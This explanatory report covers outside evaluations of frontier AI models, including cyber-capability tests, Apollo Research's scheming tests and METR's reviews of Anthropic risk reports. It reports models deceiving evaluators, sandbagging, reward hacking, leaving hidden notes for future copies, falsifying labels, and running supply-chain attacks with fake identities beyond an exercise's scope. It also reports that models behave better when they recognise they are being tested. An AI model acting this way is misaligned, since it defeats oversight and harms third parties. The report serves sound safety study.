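The token budget has a similar effect. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models process, and a larger budget lets a model explore more options and correct more errors. When AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as performance at a given budget and say clearly that it is a lower bound.

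It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $100 on average and works one time in five, an attacker who can keep trying should expect to spend $500 per success. That is little protection for a valuable target, even though a 20% success rate may look reassuring.

Better tools can even overturn a ranking. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap, so the original ranking had partly measured how well the models performed without one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy should be read with the same caution, and AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

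To compare models fairly, evaluators need to keep the tools and budget the same, so they can't always use the strongest setup. A shared setup may also suit one model better than another. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to state whether they are comparing models, looking for the limits of one model's ability, or testing its safeguards. It gives METR's time horizon as a good example of a standardised comparison. OpenAI also wants evaluators to include a baseline run with Codex. It has an interest in this because Codex is its own coding product, but the request is sensible for OpenAI's models because many users will have the same tool.

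Scores can also be too high. METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or its scoring without doing the intended work. When METR stopped counting these successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### From a measurement to a safeguard

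OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which defines its High and Critical ratings, to decide what protections to apply based on evidence of a model's capabilities. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

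OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the forthcoming Astra model. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because a company can strengthen protections before anyone has demonstrated the full ability. It also makes poor elicitation more dangerous, since an artificially low score could lead the company to rule the level out wrongly.

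OpenAI stated in its system card of 17 November that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks later and said that they supported the rating, particularly the condition about new attacks on hardened targets. However, the setup error let the models skip part of the work of getting in, which weakens the evidence for an attack "from beginning to end". Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's definition allows both meanings.

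AISI probably didn't cause the rating by itself, because OpenAI was already treating Critical as possible in August, but AISI may have influenced the launch. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. This account gives the order of events but doesn't attribute the changes to AISI's findings. The published results came too late to affect the launch, but they were useful to defenders. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

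OpenAI limits the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cyber requests to approved security users in its Daybreak programme, and continues to monitor them. For GPT-6 Astra, it had already made refusals stricter for accounts it considers higher risk and expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to include more context. OpenAI also describes a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) that can block even internal use.

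OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may attract attention, so monitoring matters as well as refusals.

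METR's capability measurements reach developers less directly. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one demanding optimisation task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR later studied research speed at Anthropic with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

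## Outside tests for deception, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research mostly tests what a model tends to do, especially whether it deceives the people it works for, whereas cyber ranges and timed tasks measure what a model can do. It worries mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. *Scheming research* lists Apollo's work for sixteen system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, twelve from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Readers can therefore follow one kind of test over two years and see what became of the results.

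Apollo's tests typically give a model a job in a simulated workplace where deception would be useful. In one, the model finds documents saying that the developer won't deploy it if it performs too well, and the evaluators check whether it deliberately scores badly, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. In another, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and the evaluators compare the report with the readings. Where the developer allows it, they also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

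### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early checkpoint, and it printed Apollo's summary in the system card. In these tests, the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the checkpoint wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

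The tests were artificial. Most of them used a system prompt telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", none used an ordinary assistant's prompt, and one fictional employer was named "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic pointed this out, and it means the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But the tests' artificiality doesn't explain why one model does much worse on them than another, and Anthropic called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

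Anthropic says it had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most, though not all, of Apollo's findings to a separate fault in the early checkpoints, which obeyed almost any system prompt, however harmful. One early checkpoint, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, went looking for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to fine-tuning. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) adds that early alignment tests influenced training mainly in a general way, for example by affecting how much harmlessness training the model received.

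Anthropic then released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Apollo hadn't shared the full details, so Anthropic used similar scenarios of its own and judged that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. After the release, and with Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared the early checkpoint with the released model and found that the released model schemed at a significantly lower rate.

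There is good evidence that the problem shrank, because the retest used tests whose details Anthropic had never fully seen. The evidence that Apollo caused the change is weaker, since Anthropic says its own staff had already found the problem. Apollo's advice also mattered because it became public. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported it the day after the card came out. The advice was about a checkpoint that Anthropic went on to retrain, but a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 against it.

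### Training o3 and o4-mini against covert actions

Four months later, Apollo and OpenAI published a study for which Apollo helped train the models as well as test them. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo built training environments and led the evaluations and analysis. The two teams shared their training and test data. Apollo also got limited access to the models' chains of thought, which ordinary customers don't see.

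The study used "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, as a stand-in for scheming. The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to share its reasoning with people and to refuse and escalate when it can't comply. During training the model had to read these principles and reason about them before acting, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment.

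The training environments covered only one kind of misbehaviour, secretly breaking rules. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in all, that also covered sabotage, sandbagging and other failures. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these results:

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
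| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Samples that mention an evaluation, before | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Samples that mention an evaluation, after | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but serious failures still occurred. In very rare cases, a model invented new principles or badly misrepresented the ones it had learned. The reduction was fairly durable. When the researchers gave o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

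In a harder trial, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the new training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming found cases where the model still acted on it. A capable schemer might also resist the training, which the researchers didn't make the model do.

The last two rows of the table show that after the anti-scheming training, both models more often wrote that they were probably in an evaluation. This complicates the result because such evaluation awareness can make a model behave better during a test than it would elsewhere. The anti-scheming training wasn't the only cause, since the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% in a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capabilities.

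Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought to test whether awareness of evaluation changed its behaviour. When they removed reasoning about evaluation, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning directly.

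The models' stated awareness of being tested can't explain the whole improvement, however. After training, o3 mentioned an evaluation in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of them without that awareness, this would explain only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall, assuming both averages cover similar samples. The rest must come from better behaviour or from awareness that the model didn't write down, and the test scores don't show how much each contributed.

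### Why training against a test weakens it

A behavioural test is useful because people can infer from it how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested. That inference depends on the model having had no special reason to do well on the test. Once a developer trains a model to pass, a good score could mean that the model has stopped deceiving people, or that it has learned to recognise the kind of situation in which trainers punish deception.

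This problem affects every benchmark to some extent, but it is particularly bad for deception tests. If a model trained on arithmetic tests learns only those questions, new questions will expose the failure. But a model that has learned to conceal its deception may also conceal it on new tests, and so pass them.

OpenAI and Apollo knew this, so they had different researchers build the test environments using different methods, which meant the models couldn't simply have memorised the answers. But the environments could still resemble one another unintentionally; for example, each has a fictional setting and a convenient opportunity to cheat. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it noticed these features could do well on all 26 evaluations.

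One result gives some reason to suspect this. OpenAI also tested the models on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception usually means something like claiming to have fixed code that is still broken. The deception rate in those conversations fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the drop isn't directly comparable with the thirtyfold one. OpenAI doesn't fully understand the gap between the two results, but names evaluation awareness as one possible factor.

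Sharing the test data made sense for a joint study, but it made later evaluations harder to trust. Apollo had withheld the details of its tests from Anthropic, so Apollo's retest of Claude Opus 4 was fairly clean evidence. OpenAI had the tests from the joint study. It may well have kept them out of its later training, but outsiders can't verify that.

### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 the developers' cards were much longer, and evaluation awareness was much more common. Apollo had found strong awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains alignment tests by both Apollo and AISI.

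AISI built a new test after several real incidents in which models had attacked targets outside their assigned exercises. It put Astra in a very difficult simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so no real system was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions. These included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to win its maintainers' trust.

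When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs, a large improvement from a small change in wording. But Astra had often considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning and broken them anyway, so it wasn't simply overlooking them.

OpenAI had run a related test itself, planting an extra target outside the assigned one in a set of very hard hacking problems, a design prompted by the Hugging Face hack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the extra target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that Astra's result was limited evidence because the test involved only two planted services. AISI's result shows that the warning was justified, since Astra went outside its assigned task in about one run in eight in a fairly similar exercise.

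AISI also checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research unprompted and found no instances. In November, however, OpenAI found that Astra had quietly underperformed on internal red-teaming and other safety research tasks, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

Apollo had three days for testing, including two with high-volume access to a checkpoint whose chain of thought it could read. In one of its six test environments, the model labelled data for simulated research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs. The original rate would have produced about 34 runs with falsified labels, so the explanation almost certainly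 made a difference.

The gap between the two models is also far too large to be due to chance. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the rate of evaluation awareness was high. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.5's rate at the second-highest setting was 27.7%. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more useful, but Apollo had no access to that model's chain of thought.

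### How much awareness can hide

A simple calculation shows when awareness matters. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction a of its test runs and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognise the test, evaluators will observe

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If Astra recognises half of the runs as tests (a = 0.5), its true rate is twice the observed one, so 0.17% would become 0.34%, still tiny. For its true rate to match GPT-5.6 Sol's 36%, Astra would have to recognise about 99.5% of the runs.

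The 10,000 runs all used the same scenario. If something in it reveals that it is a test, a model could recognise nearly every run, and more runs wouldn't help. Evaluators would need more varied and realistic scenarios, which are hard to build in three days. The model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so the 50.6% is best treated as a minimum.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered in its reasoning that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the exercise. If it attacked only because it knew nobody would be harmed, the 12% would overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions. A model that treats real systems as fake is dangerous whatever its intentions.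 AISI was running further experiments to see how much the belief that it was in a simulation affected Astra.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

In May 2026 Apollo and AVERI, another AI evaluation organisation, argued that outsiders can no longer rely on black-box tests for deception. At a minimum, they asked for the unedited chain of thought, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. They also asked to see the model's activations, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations had found unwritten awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

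Apollo and AVERI's most ambitious request was for versions of a model that developers can steer. Anthropic had found internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. When it suppressed them during testing, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outsiders who can only prompt a model can't repeat this experiment, so they can't check whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test. Apollo and AVERI therefore proposed that outsiders get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

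Developers have serious reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators deeper access to their models. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for hacking, it paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers running riskier evaluations. A company that restricts its own staff like this will be reluctant to let another organisation run code on the machines that hold the weights. Fine-tuning access adds the risk that an evaluator could remove the model's refusals and a thief could steal the modified model.

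Apollo and AVERI replied that evaluators could do the sensitive work in protected, isolated environments, but left the technical details to future research. Their answer is therefore incomplete for a developer that has to decide before a launch. As a compromise, the developer could run the evaluator's code itself and return the results, though the evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had used the right model and left nothing out.

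Apollo stands to gain from this argument, because deeper access would make its own assessments more valuable. Still, the parity proposal seems right to the extent that a developer bases its public claims on such methods. If Anthropic needed to suppress its model's awareness of being tested to judge it, an outsider can hardly confirm that judgement without doing the same. Activations won't settle everything, though, because a pattern associated with tests might also affect other behaviour. Developers could also weaken this evidence by training models not to show such patterns, just as they can weaken behavioural tests.

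### The system card as a channel

System cards have made outside findings much easier to find and cite. Anthropic published advice against deploying its model, though it didn't have to, and OpenAI published Apollo's view that the favourable results from Apollo's own tests proved little. The public would probably have seen neither if the findings had been reported privately.

The developer still decides how prominent each finding is. In the original Astra card, the alignment chapter starts on page 20, and OpenAI put the outside tests at the end, on pages 41 to 43. Apollo's part is two paragraphs long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven points the company considers most important and mentions neither Apollo nor AISI. Its third point is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

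AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days after the card, reports that Astra carried out such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The card doesn't include that comparison. AISI may not have finished it in time, and it tested Astra without the filters designed to block such attacks. But the result counts directly against OpenAI's headline claim about scope. OpenAI's other tests did show improvement, so the results together suggest that Astra stayed within its limits better in some situations and worse in at least one.

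The figures differ too. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) takes the 29.2% from AISI's tests, whereas the card reports 60 of 499, or 12%. The two may count different scenarios or actions, so both may be correct, but someone who read only the card would see a figure less than half as large. OpenAI revised the card several times in September, and its list of changes up to the 29th includes none to AISI's results.

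It is also hard to tell whose words are in a card. Anthropic quoted Apollo's conclusions on Claude Opus 4 and put its own reply underneath, so readers could see where the two disagreed. The Astra card describes Apollo's work in the third person ("Apollo believes"), and one sentence in the AISI passage begins "We note" without making clear who "we" are. This ambiguity matters more because OpenAI has the right to approve what its assessors publish. Quoting the evaluator and replying separately, as Anthropic did, would remove the ambiguity with little effort.

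Evaluators sometimes correct their own findings. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gave slightly lower deception rates than the system card, because Apollo had adopted a stricter definition of a covert action in one environment. GPT-5's rate was 2.46%, about half of o3's 5.12%. Apollo also no longer considered a correlation it had found to be clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better when it recognised a test. A reader of the card alone would have missed both corrections. The o3 figure is also far below the 13% from the joint study, so these percentages mean little without the list of scenarios tested.

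OpenAI responded publicly to doubts about its alignment evidence by revising the card on 9 September. It explained which tests it had built after training and gave more detail on how evaluation awareness limits the results. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the same evidence on similar grounds. OpenAI doesn't say what prompted the revision, so it isn't a documented response to any particular critic.

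### Whether later cards follow up

Later cards rarely report what became of an earlier outside finding. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published less than three months after Apollo's warning, has an alignment chapter that covers Anthropic's behavioural audit, its tests of misbehaviour by agents and an update on model welfare, but the addendum has no section for a repeat of Apollo's tests. Apollo next appeared in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it found sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The clearest evidence that Anthropic had reduced the original problem is therefore still Apollo's own retest, which appeared outside the cards.

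OpenAI's cards have more continuity, because Apollo usually compares each new model with recent ones. For example, it reported that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on scheming tests, and that GPT-5.4's rates of covert deception were comparable with those of two predecessors. These comparisons show a trend, but they don't link specific faults to repairs. The closest they come is the fall in falsified labels from 36% to 0.17%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had worked on that fault or whether Apollo's earlier results contributed to the fall, and Apollo declined to treat the low rate as good evidence that the model had improved.

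## METR checks Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. It is broader than a system card, which describes a particular model. After a pilot in 2025, Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR reviewed parts of both. METR's main task was to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions.

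### A survey of sixteen employees

Both reviews considered automated research and development (R&D). If models could do the work of AI researchers, AI might improve too fast for people to keep it under control. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't close to being able to do this, and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

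Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% could have ticked that box, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey would not have shown that the chance was very low.

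METR also thought the framing might have nudged people towards that answer. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and its introduction explained that the answers would help rule that tier in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. That may be right, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it read only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic checked only the answers that implied higher risk, so if one of the other eleven employees had misread the question, the mistake would have stayed in the results.

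More fundamentally, METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely used. The question was also about full replacement, but progress could become much faster without it if AI ran all the experiments, wrote the code and analysed the results while people chose only the direction of research.

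METR graded the main steps in Anthropic's argument separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, and isn't very close | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

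METR could agree with the last claim because it had other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. Without that evidence, it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic. Those months are reassuring about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have known how they would turn out when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

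The review was also slow compared with model development. METR began on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the February report nor the review covered.

### What Anthropic agreed to change

METR delivered two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make in response. Comparing the two shows which criticisms METR thought Anthropic would act on.

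The most important correction concerned Anthropic's report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five employees who had first given a different answer had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR thought it more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one didn't directly answer.

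The other correction concerned the word "modest". The survey question was about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but the report left the word out, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. A model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones.

METR kept every other criticism in its updated review. The corrections made the survey's result more accurate but didn't make the survey better evidence, and Anthropic couldn't have fixed the survey's wording or size after the fact. The corrections are still unusually easy to trace to an outsider, because METR identified the two errors and described the expected revisions as a response to its review. But METR wrote the updated review before the revised report appeared, so the comparison shows what METR expected Anthropic to change, not the final wording.

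For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and a clearer account of how long each person had used the model. It also wanted participants to be able to choose an answer such as "<1% chance" or enter any percentage. Separately, it suggested that Anthropic report measures that might give earlier warning, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms or its spending on research.

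### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's next report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It ran to 186 pages. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude was now writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

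In its August argument, Anthropic paid more attention to how much AI was speeding up research. METR had said in May that such a speedup could be dangerous well before research was fully automated. The shift fits METR's advice, but Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of its progress in February and had shared some of the results with METR, so the advice may not have caused it. The shift also isn't evidence that Anthropic adopted METR's recommendations to enlarge the staff survey, reword it or add finer answer options.

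In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. METR could partly check that assumption because Anthropic had given it the private version of the report.

Anthropic publicly described its research as much faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

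The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess of 1.97 was below two, but it was misleading about the uncertainty. The 1.5% gap was far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate, and readers of the public version could not tell how close to two the company thought the figure was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered.

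### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wrote the August review as part of a larger investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published both on the same day. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the work took roughly half a person-year, whereas Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

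METR's team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It also examined figures on headcount, AI use, training and computing power, and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so its analysis relied on Anthropic's measurements.

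Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if it was really 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

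### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The index uses an S-shaped curve, much as METR's time horizon does:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can fit all the results at once to place models on the same scale, even if the models weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

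METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, since a model can help with research long before its public release. In METR's main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models affect this result. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7.

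The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about the method, which is at least as important. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimates can differ this much because capability has no natural unit. Whether a ten-point gain near the top of the index is as large as one lower down depends on how much harder METR assumes the top tasks are. If it assumes they are much harder, recent progress looks faster.

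Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. The comparison period can have this effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rate should have been 13.5, the ratio is 1.4, even though recent progress is the same. METR considered it possible that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low in this way. Another possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case its own record may be a better guide to its progress.

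The index also has weaknesses when it measures the most capable models. When Anthropic used it for Claude Mythos Preview, most available benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Choosing different but equally reasonable benchmarks could also change how strong the model looked.

The benchmark data therefore make some acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling. METR also based its judgement of "around twice" on evidence that the public can't see.

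### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A faster rise in the index doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI had earlier tested whether a straight line or an accelerating curve better predicted data that neither had been fitted to. It found that its own index had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That was an advance in how people built models. Anthropic also credited human research for the upward bend in its own scores around the time of Claude Mythos Preview.

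By October 2026, METR thought AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the increase in the pace of progress, not of all progress. If the estimate of 1.9 is right, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI's growing contribution would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and other changes would account for the rest. Accepting that Anthropic's pace of progress nearly doubled therefore doesn't require accepting that AI alone doubled it.

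The interviews help explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. They mostly described AI helping people with research, though they also reported early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training.

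In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its doubts about the February survey. Even if the figure is accurate, the overall effect could be much smaller. If half the time on a project goes to staff work and half to waiting for training runs, making the staff work 12 times faster cuts the total to about 54% of the original time, so the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Running experiments faster also doesn't guarantee useful results, since they can all fail.

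### The terms of METR's access

On 15 October, during the investigation, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It wanted its evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

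METR would publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but could require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, provided it didn't reveal the redacted material. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out these terms.

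The new terms were a clear improvement on the earlier arrangements. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report altogether. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review of another part of the August report, because METR had taken on that work before the new terms.

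| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's R&D section | Report, unpublished supplement, answers to questions | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| November assessment of research speed | Internal data, private report, interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
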